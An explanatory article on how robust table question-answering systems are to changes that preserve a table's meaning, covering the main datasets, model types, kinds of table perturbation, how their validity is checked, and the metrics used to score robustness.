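# Robustness of table question answering to changes that preserve a table's meaning

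## Table question answering and the systems that do it

Table question answering, or table QA, is the task of answering a natural-language question from the contents of one or more tables. The table may be a Wikipedia list, a page of a financial report or a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. The person asking wants a name or a number without having to write a database query. A table QA system is robust if it keeps giving the same correct answer when the table's headers, contents, order or layout change but its meaning does not.

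A small invented table of tournament finals will serve as an example:

| Year | Host | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lisbon | Norway | Chile | 3–1 |
| 2013 | Oslo | Chile | Ghana | 2–0 |
| 2015 | Accra | Norway | Japan | 1–0 |
| 2017 | Kyoto | Ghana | Norway | 4–2 |

"Who was the runner-up in 2013?" is a lookup question because its answer, Ghana, is in a single cell. "How many finals did Norway win?" is a counting question, whose answer is not in any cell. The system has to count the two Norway entries in the Winner column and ignore the one under Runner-up.

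Research on the task has grown quickly. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys 277 papers up to April 2026, 101 of them from 2025. In the settings it describes, some systems receive the table with the question, while others must first find it in a large pool. Tables come as text or as images, flat or with nested headers, and answers range from a single word to several sentences. Most robustness tests use the simplest setting, with one flat table supplied as text and a short answer that a program can score.

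### The datasets behind the tests

Most of these tests borrow their questions from four older datasets. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) built WikiTableQuestions from Wikipedia tables with at least eight rows and five columns. They paid crowd workers to write trivia questions, using prompts that encouraged calculation or words like "first", and kept only the answers on which at least two other workers agreed, which left about 69% of the questions. Of 200 examples they sorted by hand, only 13.5% could be answered with a simple lookup, while 24.5% involved superlatives such as "most" or "last" and 15% involved counts, sums or similar operations.

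To build WikiSQL, introduced in *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) first generated random queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, then used a template to turn each into stilted English. One crowd worker paraphrased the English and two more checked the paraphrase. The questions are simpler as a result, and answering one means filtering some rows, picking a column and perhaps counting.

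*Answering Complicated Question Intents Expressed in Decomposed Question Sequences* (Iyyer, Yih and Chang, 2016) introduced SQA (Sequential Question Answering). Workers broke long WikiTableQuestions questions into short conversations, along the lines of "Which countries have won?" followed by "Which of those also lost a final?" They answered by clicking on the table, so every answer is a cell or a set of cells, and no question requires counting.

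*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) pairs each table from a financial report with at least two paragraphs from the same report. Finance students were hired to write the questions. About 42% of the questions require arithmetic. About 45% can be answered from the table alone, and a test of table changes can use only those questions.

| Dataset | Questions | Tables | Source | Typical question |
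|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 22,033 | 2,108 | Wikipedia | Superlatives, counts, arithmetic |
| SQA | 17,553, in 6,066 sequences | 982 | WikiTableQuestions | Short follow-ups with cells as answers |
| WikiSQL | 80,654 | 24,241 | Wikipedia | Filter, then look up or aggregate |
| TAT-QA | 16,552 | 2,757 | 182 financial reports | Arithmetic over table and text |

Three of the four datasets draw on Wikipedia, and SQA reuses WikiTableQuestions. A result that holds on three datasets may therefore cover less variety than it seems to.

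### Fine-tuned table models

Most systems in the earlier robustness studies are small models, under about a billion parameters, trained on tables and then on one of the datasets above. The usual example, *TAPAS* (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), starts from BERT, an older Google model that turns a text into one vector per word piece. TAPAS flattens the table into a sequence of words, puts the question in front, and adds to each word piece several embeddings, learned vectors that record where it came from. The "Ghana" in the 2013 row has one embedding for "column 4" and another for "row 2". Numbers and dates also have a rank embedding, so 2017 has the top rank in the Year column whichever row it is in.

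TAPAS then predicts a probability for every cell, set to zero outside one chosen column, and an operation, which can be count, sum, average or none. For the lookup question, it should select the Ghana cell and no operation. For the counting question, it should select the two Norway cells under Winner and the "count" operation, and ordinary code then counts the selected cells.

Training it is harder than that makes it sound, because the data supplies the final number and not the cells that produced it. Herzig and colleagues get around this with a soft version of each operation and an expected answer:

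*expected answer = Σ p(operation) × result(operation)*

The soft result of "count" is the sum of the cell probabilities. If the four Winner cells have probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the soft count is 1.9, and training pushes it towards the correct answer, 2. But selecting the wrong cells, Chile and Ghana, also gives 2. Herzig and colleagues observe that the number of wrong selections that give the right answer can grow quickly with the size of the table. The model can learn to prefer the right cells only from other training examples.

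TAPEX has no special machinery for rows and columns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *TAPEX*, trained a text-to-text model to imitate a SQL engine: given a table and a synthetic query, it writes out the result. It then answers English questions in the same way, by generating the answer as text. Its accuracy was 57.5% on WikiTableQuestions and 89.5% on WikiSQL. *OmniTab* (2022), which trains TAPEX further, spells out the flat string that goes in. For the table of finals it would begin:

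```
how many finals did Norway win? col: Year | Host | Winner | Runner-up | Score
row 1: 2011 | Lisbon | Norway | Chile | 3–1 row 2: 2013 | Oslo | Chile | ...
```

TAPAS and TAPEX both receive the header, the cells and their order as input. They receive the row order twice, through the sequence itself and through explicit row numbers. *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering* (2025) tries a variant without the numbers, on the grounds that absolute row markers can make it harder for a model to ignore row order. TAPAS was also pre-trained only on tables with the header across the top, 6.2 million in all.

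### Pipeline systems

A pipeline system first produces a query, a program or a selection of cells, and then executes it on the table. Seq2SQL, the model that Zhong and colleagues released with WikiSQL, is a pure case. Its input contains the question and the column names and no cells at all. It chooses an operation (count), points to a column, and writes the filter condition, with words it copies from the question:

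```
SELECT COUNT(Year) FROM finals WHERE Winner = "Norway"
```

A database engine runs the query and returns 2. The model never received the rows, so shuffling them cannot affect the query it writes, but renaming "Winner" to "Champion" changes a large part of its input. If the table had "NOR" where the question has "Norway", the query would run without an error and return a count of 0.

A system that executes queries can still depend on row order, though. The parser that Pasupat and Liang built for WikiTableQuestions converts the table into a graph in which each row is linked to the next row and to its own row number. For the question "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?", the query they give as correct finds the rows for Greece, takes the one with the highest row number and returns its year. This gives the right answer only if the rows are in date order, and if they are shuffled,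 the same query may return 1896.

Later pipelines use a large language model to write the query. In Binder, for example, GPT-3.5 writes the query and an interpreter runs it. TAPAS is harder to classify. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024) classes it as a pipeline system because it selects cells before calculating, but its input is much more like TAPEX's than Seq2SQL's.

### Language models given a serialized table

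A general-purpose language model can do the whole job from a prompt. Somebody writes the table out as a string, a step known as serialization, and places it next to the question. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, describe this as the dominant approach to table QA. The string may be Markdown, CSV, JSON or HTML, and the choice affects what the model has to work out. Here is the 2013 row in Markdown and then in JSON:

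```
| 2013 | Oslo | Chile | Ghana | 2–0 |
{"Year": 2013, "Host": "Oslo", "Winner": "Chile", "Runner-up": "Ghana", "Score": "2–0"}
```

In the Markdown line, only their shared fourth position connects Ghana to "Runner-up". JSON puts the label right beside the value but makes the prompt much longer. According to Zhou, Ma and colleagues, no format seems to be best across datasets and models.

A 2026 study examined how language models look up a cell in a table. The models it studied first match the question to a header, then locate the cell by counting the separators between cells, and finally copy out the value. If this holds generally, lookup depends partly on position, so a change of layout would probably matter even when the model can correctly interpret a term such as "runner-up".

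So the model has the table's header, cells and order, but it has no separate calculator. Unless somebody connects it to a tool, it produces the count of Norway's wins the same way it produces any other word.

### Agents with a code sandbox

An agent is a language model that inspects files and runs code over several steps before it answers. *Evolving from Lessons* (2026) traces a line of systems from Binder through Dater to ReAcTable. Dater uses a language model to split up the question and extract the relevant part of the table. ReAcTable alternates between reasoning and running code.

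Given the table of finals, an agent might load the file into a dataframe (the table object in the Python library pandas), print the column names and first few rows, write and run a line of code that counts the rows with Norway under Winner, and read the result. If the code fails, the model receives the error message. The answering agent in *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) also receives the serialized table and may revise its code up to three times.

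*SleuthBench* (2026) goes further and keeps the table out of the prompt, on the grounds that language models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell. Each agent runs on a model such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and gets a question, a Python tool and a 1,000-row dataframe. The model receives only the parts of the table that its code prints, which may be the header and a few rows. Whether row order matters then depends on the code. Counting the rows that match a filter on the Winner column gives the same result in any order, but fetching the last row does not.

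Very large tables don't fit in the prompt, which leaves little choice of method. *TableRoute* (November 2026) compares three families of methods: direct answering from the full table, reduction of the table to its relevant parts, and code execution. Its largest tables require code execution. Fine-tuning is also still used. Zhou, Ma and colleagues find state-of-the-art results both from systems with extra training and from agents without it. The trained systems tend to lose accuracy outside the domain of their training data, and the agents take more time and use more tokens.

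### Order, and answers that bypass the cells

A relational table has no inherent row or column order. With the header kept on top, the example's four data rows can be ordered in 24 ways and its five columns in 120, which makes 2,880 arrangements with identical information. A language model processes the table as a sequence, so each arrangement is a different input. Dong and colleagues call this a mismatch between the meaning of a table and the structure of the model, and most research on robustness starts from this mismatch.

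Order-sensitive questions such as "what is in the last row?" are exceptions, because their answers do depend on how the table is displayed. Dong and colleagues put them at around 1% on average in the benchmarks they use, while Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues screened WikiTableQuestions with a word list and removed about 10% of it. The word list presumably also caught questions in which "first" means "earliest", and that dataset has plenty of those, given the prompts its writers worked from.

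Accuracy on the original tables has risen substantially. Pasupat and Liang's parser reached 37.1% on WikiTableQuestions in 2015. *MoCA-Agent* (2026) lists 48.7% for TAPAS, 62.8% for OmniTab and 67.3% for Chain-of-Table, a 2024 prompting method that used Google's PaLM 2. These accuracy figures don't show how a system reached its answers.

That matters because systems can rely on shortcuts, which are cues that yield correct answers on a test set without using the relevant cells. The example table runs in year order, so a system that always returns the host in the last row will correctly answer Kyoto to the question "Which city hosted the most recent final?" without comparing any years. If the 2017 row is moved to the top, the same system will wrongly answer Accra.

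Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give an apparent example of this in *TableFormer*. They gave TAPAS a table of two songs, with lengths 5:02 and 5:00, and asked for the longest. TAPAS answered 5:00, but when they moved the first row to the end, it answered 5:02. They attribute this to a learned preference for values near the end of a table. Two songs don't prove much, but such a preference would have an obvious source in table QA datasets, where rows are mostly sorted, as Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues point out. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also found in *ROBUT* that WikiTableQuestions answers often come from the first three or last two rows.

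The cue can also lie outside the table. Many people know when Greece last held the Summer Olympics, and a language model could also answer that question without a table. In 2015 Pasupat and Liang tried to answer 50 of their questions from Freebase, a large public database of facts, and answered only 20% of them. A current model has much more to draw on, since its training text very probably includes the same Wikipedia pages. Zhou, Ma and colleagues warn that scores on WikiTableQuestions may be too high for this reason.

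## Ways to change a table without changing the answer

If somebody renames the "Runner-up" column of the finals table to "Second place", or moves the 2017 row to the top, Ghana is still the runner-up of 2013. Robustness tests depend on changes like these. Stated formally, a change *d* to a table *T* preserves meaning for a question *Q* if

*Answer(Q, d(T)) = Answer(Q, T)*

"Answer" here means the correct answer, not a system's output. Whether a change preserves the answer depends on the question. Deleting the Host column doesn't change the answer to "Who was the runner-up in 2013?" but makes "Which city hosted the 2013 final?" unanswerable. Reordering the rows removes no facts, so the same reordered table can be used for almost any question.

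But an edit can keep the answer the same without preserving what the table says. If somebody changed the 2017 score from 4–2 to 5–2, Norway would still have won two finals, but the table would contain a false fact. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues make edits of this kind on purpose, to test how well models calculate with unfamiliar numbers. In one of their examples, a candidate's votes rise from 15 to 1,500, while the person with the fewest votes stays the same.

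Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, a test of agents on spreadsheets and CSV files, give a stricter condition. They treat an answer as the end of a path of steps. At step *k*, *F_k* is 1 if the table supplies accurate, sufficient and consistent evidence for the step, and *R_k* is 1 if the model can take the step from that evidence. The model can reach the correct answer only if

*F_1 R_1 × F_2 R_2 × … × F_K R_K = 1*

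A valid change keeps the answer the same and every *F_k* at 1. If a model answers correctly on the original table but fails on the perturbed one, either one of its own steps has failed or the answer changed by chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. An invalid change also produces wrong answers, by setting some *F_k* to 0. The two kinds of failure look identical in an accuracy score, so the reliability of a robustness result depends on the evidence that its changes were valid.

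### Reordering, transposing and rewriting the string

Dong and colleagues treat a table as a matrix *T* with *m* columns and *n* + 1 rows, the first of which is the header. Any reordered version is then

*P_r T P_c*

where *P_r* and *P_c* are permutation matrices, made of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. *P_r* rearranges the rows and *P_c* the columns. Fixing the top-left entry of *P_r* at 1 keeps the header row at the top. The data rows can take *n*! orders and the columns *m*!, which gives *n*! × *m*! legal arrangements, including the original.

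The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the size of the table. The finals table has 2,880, a table with eight data rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion, and adding one row and one column raises that to about 130 billion. A table with ten data rows and five columns, roughly the average size in the WikiTableQuestions set that Dong and colleagues use, has 435 million. Nobody can test them all, so a study of reordering either samples a few orders at random or searches for ones that cause wrong answers.

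A full shuffle can show that order matters, but not which positions cause errors. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues therefore also move only the row that contains the answer, placing it at random within the top, middle or bottom third of the table. For columns they use a front half and a back half, since most tables have fewer columns than rows.

Transposition turns the rows into columns:

| Year | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 |
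|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Lisbon | Oslo | Accra | Kyoto |
| Winner | Norway | Chile | Norway | Ghana |
| Runner-up | Chile | Ghana | Japan | Norway |
| Score | 3–1 | 2–0 | 1–0 | 4–2 |

This table contains all the same facts, but no choice of *P_r* and *P_c* produces it, because the labels now run down the left side. A system that has learned to look for column names in the top row will find four years there instead.

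A change of serialization keeps the table's grid but writes it as a different string, as in the Markdown and JSON versions of the 2013 row. It usually preserves the table's meaning because every cell keeps its row and column, but it can alter data types. A CSV file does not record whether "007" is a code or the number 7, so a careless conversion can drop the zeros. Shi and colleagues reject a reordered spreadsheet if even one cell has changed from the text "1" to the number 1.

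### Renaming, splitting, masking and adding columns

Zhao and colleagues thought rules and models could not match the range of human wording, so they hired 15 graduate students to make most of the changes in their benchmark, RobuT. For synonyms, the students picked the columns that could be renamed and consulted a thesaurus website, changing "runner-up" to "second place", for example. For abbreviations, a program collected candidates from an abbreviation website, and the students decided whether each one suited the table.

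The same annotators changed whole columns in three ways. The first is column extension, which splits one column into several that together hold the same content. In the finals table, Score could become "Winner's goals" and "Runner-up's goals", so 2–0 would become 2 and 0.

Column masking removes a column whose contents a reader can work out from the others. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a Ranking column that follows from Total Points. If the finals table had a Total Goals column, an annotator could mask it, because a reader can get the total by adding the two numbers in each score.

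To add columns, the annotators used the three most similar tables that a retrieval program found in a large collection of web tables, and chose columns that fitted the subject. They could add Attendance to the finals table, for example, but not Population. Zhao and colleagues did not edit the values in existing cells because such edits might change the answer and would take longer to check.

### Changing values, shape and surroundings

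Shi and colleagues rewrite values under strict rules. They may store a number as text with thousands separators, turn decimals into percentages, rewrite an unambiguous date, or replace true and false with yes and no. They also convert units, but only when the conversion factor is exact, which rules out currencies. If the finals table had an Attendance column with the value 48,000, the new header could be "Attendance (thousands)" and the new value 48.

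They also require that the question can't be answered correctly without noticing the new unit. "How many people attended the 2013 final?" would qualify, but "Which final had the largest attendance?" would not, because its answer is the same whether or not the system notices the change.

Reshaping keeps the values and reorganises the table around them. The finals table is in wide format, with one row for each final. In long format each row holds a single fact, and the four finals take up sixteen rows, of which these are the four for 2013:

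| Year | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Host | Oslo |
| 2013 | Winner | Chile |
| 2013 | Runner-up | Ghana |
| 2013 | Score | 2–0 |

After the table is reshaped, a system has to filter on two columns, Field and Value, to count Norway's wins. Shi and colleagues accept a reshaped file only if the reverse operation restores every value.

They also split a table into linked files, such as one with Year, Host and Score and another with Year, Winner and Runner-up. Answering "Which city hosted the final that Chile won?" then requires joining the files on Year. The joining column must have a unique value in every row, no file may be enough to answer the question on its own, and rejoining the files must restore the original text exactly. For Excel workbooks, they also divide records among sheets or place related columns under a shared header, such as "Teams" for "Winner" and "Runner-up".

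Another approach leaves the original table intact and adds irrelevant columns or rows. Shi and colleagues place a distractor column beside the one the question needs, such as "Planned host" beside "Host", or append two to five extra columns on the right, which may include rounded or forecast versions of a real column. They also append rows that are not real observations. For example, a fifth row might record a 2019 final that Norway won 1–0, and a new Record Type column would label that row "simulated" and the other four "observation". A system that doesn't use the label will count three Norwegian wins instead of two.

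A more radical change is to damage the table in a way that a reader can repair. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) use distortions that follow a pattern, like the errors that arise when software extracts a table from a scanned page, so a reader can work backwards to the original. They distinguish these distortions from random noise, which destroys information.

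Four of their nine types affect what a value or label means. A program may misread similar characters (57 becomes S7), insert stray symbols, swap decimal points and commas, or produce a label that does not fit its values. The other five affect the layout: a column shifts down, a row shifts sideways, several cells merge, one entry splits across several cells, or a footnote appears inside the table.

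### Three classifications compared

The three main benchmarks classify these changes differently. RobuT groups them by what the annotator edited: the header, the table content or the question. Rewording the question is outside the scope of a test of table changes. FREB-TQA groups changes by the ability being tested: finding the right cells whatever the table's structure, basing the answer on those cells, or calculating correctly when values change. TrustDABench assigns each change a level from L0 to L3 according to the scope and complexity of the edit.

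| Change | RobuT | FREB-TQA | TrustDABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a header | Header | – | L0 |
| Shuffle rows or columns | Content | Finding cells | L0 |
| Move the relevant rows or columns | – | Finding or using cells | – |
| Transpose | – | Finding cells | – |
| Split or mask a column | Content | – | – |
| Add a column | Content | – | L0 or L3 |
| Re-encode values or convert units | – | – | L1 |
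| Reshape, or split into linked files | – | – | L2 |
| Regroup headers or sheets | – | – | L2 |
| Add rows that are not data | – | – | L3 |

RobuT's scheme is the easiest to apply, but its "content" group combines two kinds of change. Shuffling leaves the text of every cell unchanged, while splitting a column rewrites the cells, so a fall in accuracy could have different causes in the two cases.

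FREB-TQA is better suited to finding the cause of a failure. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues apply their shuffles and transpositions to questions whose answer is in a single cell, so an arithmetic mistake cannot explain a failure. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how well models count or compare. The rest of the benchmark includes edits that remove evidence or change the answer, which do not test robustness to meaning-preserving changes.

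The levels in TrustDABench are its designers' estimate of difficulty, and failure rates follow them only roughly. Some placements are also debatable. A single distractor column is at L0 with the row shuffle, although "Planned host" could cause a misreading in a way that a new row order would not. None of the three benchmarks varies the serialization or damages the table, so separate studies cover those changes.

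### How researchers check that a change is valid

The main task in reordering is to find and remove order-sensitive questions. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues drop every question that contains one of thirteen words, including "first", "last", "top", "before", "after" and "next". This removes about 10% of WikiTableQuestions and 3% of TAT-QA. Dong and colleagues also start from keywords but then have people check the matches. They remove only 3.0% of WikiTableQuestions, 0% of TAT-QA and 0.6% of FeTaQA, a dataset whose answers are full sentences.

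Most of the gap probably comes from questions about time, such as "Who won the final after the one in Oslo?" The Year column determines the answer (Norway) in any row order. Without that column, "after" could only refer to the order of the rows. Whether a question is order-sensitive therefore depends on the table as well as the wording. Shi and colleagues' shuffling rule accounts for this by excluding questions about order only where the task gives no explicit key to sort by.

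The strict word list excludes questions with "first" and "last", which are the ones most open to the row-position shortcut. A benchmark without them may make systems look less dependent on position than they are.

Other changes need a judgment about meaning, so researchers have asked people to rate them. Zhao and colleagues had two evaluators rate 100 examples of each type of change from 1 to 5. The average rating was at least 4 for 95.5% of the synonym examples, 90.5% of the abbreviation examples and between 90% and 92% of the examples for each of the three column changes. When OpenAI's Codex model made the column changes instead, only 63.5% to 70% averaged at least 4. But these ratings are of general quality, and an example could read naturally and still have a different answer.

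Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues checked their edited cell values more directly. Two people who had not made the edits answered the questions from 200 of the new tables, and they gave the expected answer 92.5% and 93.5% of the time. Most of their errors were missing minus signs in percentage changes, which is reassuring about the tables, but a system could lose a few points for the same trivial reason.

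By 2026, language models were doing much of this work. In TrustDABench, one model selects suitable changes and another, Kimi-K3, edits the files. A program then runs the checks that can be automated, such as whether a shuffled table still contains exactly the same rows. Next, GPT-5.4 inspects both versions of the files and works out both answers again without seeing the editing model's plan. Finally, members of a ten-expert panel vote, and an example needs at least 90% of the votes to pass. About 86% of the candidates passed.

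The model judge is not fully independent, because its prompt includes the reference answer, which may lead it to that answer even when the table is ambiguous. The experts also see the plan and the history of the example. The strict rules have left some categories very small, with unit conversions making up 15 of the 1,135 robustness examples.

Dutta and colleagues used a program to apply 3,891 distortions to tables for 500 WikiTableQuestions questions. Claude Opus 4.5 kept 1,195 that left the table's meaning recoverable, and then narrowed these to 640 that also affected how to compute the answer. Five human annotators accepted 506 of those, 13% of the original 3,891. Evidently, distortions that are both repairable and relevant to the question are hard to produce automatically.

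On 100 examples labelled by at least two people, Dutta and colleagues' annotators agreed 83% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.11. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement. Chance agreement was this high because nearly every example that reached this stage was one to keep. Dutta and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such an imbalance and comes out at 0.79. That supports the view that the annotators usually agreed, but the sample has too few rejections to show whether they would reject the same tables.

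### Doubtful cases

Even standard abbreviations can be ambiguous. "RU" is a reasonable short form of "Runner-up", but in a table full of countries it is also the code for Russia. A person would probably work out the meaning from the cells below, but a system that reads only the headers can't use those cells. If the system fails, it would be equally fair to blame the system or the header.

Synonyms have a similar problem, and Shi and colleagues have a useful test for it: two names are not strict synonyms if they could naturally appear as separate columns in one table. They reject "supplier" and "service provider" on this ground. In the finals table, "Venue" would fail as a new name for "Host", since a table could list both the host city and the stadium. Zhao and colleagues print a renaming that would also fail, from "Competition", a column with entries such as "Friendly" and "2007 Copa América",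 to "Game". Most readers would still understand the column, but the new name means something different.

Masking a column keeps the answer the same but makes the question harder. If the Total Goals column is masked, a system asked "How many goals were there in the 2017 final?" has to interpret the score 4–2 and add the two numbers instead of looking up the total. A wrong answer might then reflect weak arithmetic rather than sensitivity to the table's form. Masking a rank column is worse, because teams with equal points may be ranked by a tie-breaking rule that isn't in the table. Few tables suit this change. RobuT has 425 masking examples from WikiTableQuestions, compared with 7,636 for row shuffling.

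Splitting a column may lower a system's score even when the system finds all the right information. The reference answer to "What was the score in 2013?" is "2–0", but after the split no cell contains it. TAPAS, which answers by selecting cells, can then select only a 2 and a 0. RobuT counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so this selection could get no credit. That may account for part of the unusually large losses on this change in WikiSQL, where every system that Zhao and colleagues tested did worse on it than on any other change.

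It is not always clear whether an added row counts as data. A row marked "simulated" plainly does not belong in a count of real finals. But Shi and colleagues also allow rows marked "control", and in a medical trial the control group consists of real patients. Their rules require a marker that makes clear whether the row counts, so ambiguous rows were kept out only if the validators noticed them.

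Damaged tables strain the formal condition itself. Suppose the Winner column slips down by one row:

| Year | Host | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lisbon | | Chile | 3–1 |
| 2013 | Oslo | Norway | Ghana | 2–0 |
| 2015 | Accra | Chile | Japan | 1–0 |
| 2017 | Kyoto | Norway | Norway | 4–2 |
| | | Ghana | | |

Read literally, this table gives Norway as the winner in 2013. The reference answer is still Chile, so the condition holds only if "Answer" means the answer after repair. Here the repair is fairly obvious, since there is a gap at the top, a stray Ghana at the bottom and a 2017 final that lists Norway as both winner and loser. The question "How many finals did Norway win?" needs no repair, because Norway still appears twice in the column. Dutta and colleagues discard examples like this because the change has no effect on the calculation.

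Other damage is more ambiguous. If an attendance of 48,000 turns into 48.000, a reader has to know either the local number format or that an attendance of 48 is implausible for a final. Dutta and colleagues also use a medical table in which a patient's systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic. This is physically impossible, but swapping the two values might not correct it, because the error could be a mistyped digit.

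When nothing in the files can resolve a contradiction, Shi and colleagues want the model to decline to answer or ask for clarification, while Dutta and colleagues reward it for repairing the table and answering anyway. The two policies are compatible as long as the table supports only one repair. If it supports several, declining to answer is sensible, but a test that accepts only the original answer will count it as a failure.

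## How robustness is scored

Suppose a system answers 100 questions from the original tables and gets 50 right, then answers them again from the perturbed tables and gets 45 right. It may have lost five correct answers and gained none, or it may have lost 20 and gained 15. The system is much less stable in the second case, but its two accuracies are the same in both cases.

To separate such cases, researchers sort the questions into four groups:

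| | Right on the perturbed table | Wrong on the perturbed table |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the original table** | RR | RW |
| **Wrong on the original table** | WR | WW |

RR, RW, WR and WW stand for the number of questions in each group, and N for the total. RW counts the lost answers and WR the gained ones.

### Scores for one pair of tables

The common scores combine these four counts in different ways. The percentages below come from RobuT, for which Zhao and colleagues shuffled the rows of WikiTableQuestions tables in 2023. Yang, Gupta and colleagues made TableFormer from TAPAS by removing its row and column numbers, among other changes.

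| Score | Formula | TAPAS | TableFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | (RR + RW) / N | 48.0 | 51.0 |
| Accuracy after | (RR + WR) / N | 40.6 | 50.9 |
| Difference | (WR − RW) / N | −7.4 | −0.1 |
| Ratio of accuracies | (RR + WR) / (RR + RW) | 84.6 | 99.8 |
| Robustness accuracy | RR / (RR + RW) | 74.8 | 97.0 |
| Attack success rate | RW / (RR + RW) | 25.2 | 3.0 |
| Variation percentage | (RW + WR) / N | 16.8 | 3.0 |

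Zhao and colleagues print only the two accuracies, their difference and the robustness accuracy, but the other scores follow from these. For every 100 questions, TAPAS has:

*RR = 0.748 × 48.0 = 35.9*

*RW = 48.0 − 35.9 = 12.1*

*WR = 40.6 − 35.9 = 4.7*

*WW = 100 − 35.9 − 12.1 − 4.7 = 47.3*

After the shuffle, 12.1% of TAPAS's answers went from right to wrong and 4.7% went from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, but 16.8% of its answers changed between right and wrong. By the same calculation, 49.5% of TableFormer's answers stayed right, 1.5% went from right to wrong and 1.4% went from wrong to right.

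The attack success rate is simply one minus the robustness accuracy, provided that both cover the same pairs of tables. The variation percentage and the difference also determine the losses and gains. If *V* is the variation percentage and *D* the difference, then

*lost = (V − D) / 2 and gained = (V + D) / 2*

When Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues transposed tables, GPT-3.5 had a difference of −17.3 points and a variation percentage of 26.2%. It therefore lost about 21.7 points from answers that became wrong and gained about 4.4 from answers that became right.

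The difference in accuracy can be zero even when many individual answers change. Yang, Gupta and colleagues trained one version of TAPAS on shuffled copies of its training tables and then tested it on SQA. Its accuracy was 63.4% both before and after a shuffle, but 9.9% of its answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The variation percentage is a lower bound on how often a system's answers change, since it leaves out questions on which the system switches from one wrong answer to another. *RoTA* (2026), which gives a language model a separate representation of the table's structure, instead reports consistency, which is the share of predictions that stay the same, whether right or wrong. When the rows and columns in the table's text were shuffled, RoTA's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 57.3%, but only 55.0% of its predictions were unchanged.

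### Scores for several versions of a table

If a benchmark has several perturbed versions of each question's table, it has to decide how to weight them. Shi and colleagues report two scores in TrustDABench. Their attack success rate pools all the versions, so a question with ten perturbed tables has ten times the weight of a question with one. The other score, robustness accuracy drop (RAD), first averages the failures within each question:

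*RAD = (1/N) × Σ c × (share of that question's perturbed tables answered wrongly)*

Here *c* is 1 if the model answered the original question correctly and 0 otherwise, and N is the total number of original questions. The sum includes only questions with at least one perturbed table.

Suppose a test has five questions and a model answers four of them correctly from the original tables. Of those four questions, one has four perturbed tables, and the model fails on three of them. Another has one perturbed table, and the model succeeds on it. The other two have none. The attack success rate is 3/5, or 60%, while RAD is (3/4 + 0)/5, or 15%. Shi and colleagues subtract RAD from the original accuracy to get a robust accuracy, here 80% − 15% = 65%.

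Questions without a perturbed table add nothing to RAD, so RAD depends on how many questions the benchmark's designers managed to create perturbed tables for. In TrustDABench, 67% of the questions from one source dataset and 86% of those from the other have perturbed tables. Shi and colleagues therefore report this coverage beside the score. RAD also counts only losses, so a model that gains as many correct answers as it loses still has a positive RAD.

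Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The Mighty ToRR*, present each example in 35 forms, which combine seven serializations with four changes of structure or none. Their robustness score depends on the gap between the best and worst result for each example:

*ToRR robustness = 1 − average of (best score − worst score)*

ToRR averages robustness scores within each of ten datasets and then across the datasets. If every answer is scored 0 or 1, the gap between a model's scores on different forms of an example is 0 whether the model is always right or always wrong, so an example that it never solves counts as perfectly robust. With only two forms, the original and one perturbed version, the ToRR score is 100% minus the variation percentage, or 83.2% for TAPAS in the row shuffle.

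The score falls as a benchmark adds forms of each example. If a model has a 2% chance of failing on each form, independently of the others, its accuracy is 98% in every format. But it gets 96% of the examples right every time with two forms, 87% with seven, and only 49% with 35, since 0.98³⁵ is about 0.49. Its ToRR score with 35 forms would also be about 0.49. Real failures cluster on difficult examples, so the decline is probably slower in practice, but a score from 35 forms is still not comparable with a score from seven.

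Some of ToRR's datasets score answers by how much their text overlaps with the reference answer, rather than as right or wrong. On its two datasets of scientific tables, every model's average score is below 0.2. The gap between the best and worst scores there will often be small simply because the best score is low.

Other studies compare averages over the whole test set. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests prompt changes in general, reports the largest drop below the unperturbed accuracy and the range between the best and worst perturbation in a group. *TableSeek* (2026), which covers search through collections of tables, uses a format robustness score whose values match the result in the worst format divided by the result in the best one. In both cases, an answer gained on one question can cancel an answer lost on another in the average.

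Worst-case accuracy avoids this cancellation. It is the share of questions that a system answers correctly on every version of the table:

*worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (lowest score for that question)*

With one original and one perturbed table, worst-case accuracy is RR/N, or 35.9% for TAPAS. Most tables have too many possible orders to test them all, so Dong and colleagues search for harmful ones. The search may miss some failures, so the accuracy it finds is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

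### Comparing systems of different ability

Robustness accuracy and attack success rate include only the questions that a system answered correctly before the table was changed. This separates robustness from general ability, but two systems can then be scored on different questions. For example, a weaker system might answer 50 easy questions correctly and lose five of them after a shuffle. A stronger system might answer the same 50 and lose the same five, but also answer 30 harder questions and lose ten of those. Its robustness accuracy would be 65/80, or 81%, against 90% for the weaker system, although it does at least as well on every question. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both systems answered correctly before the change, and would also report each system's accuracy after it.

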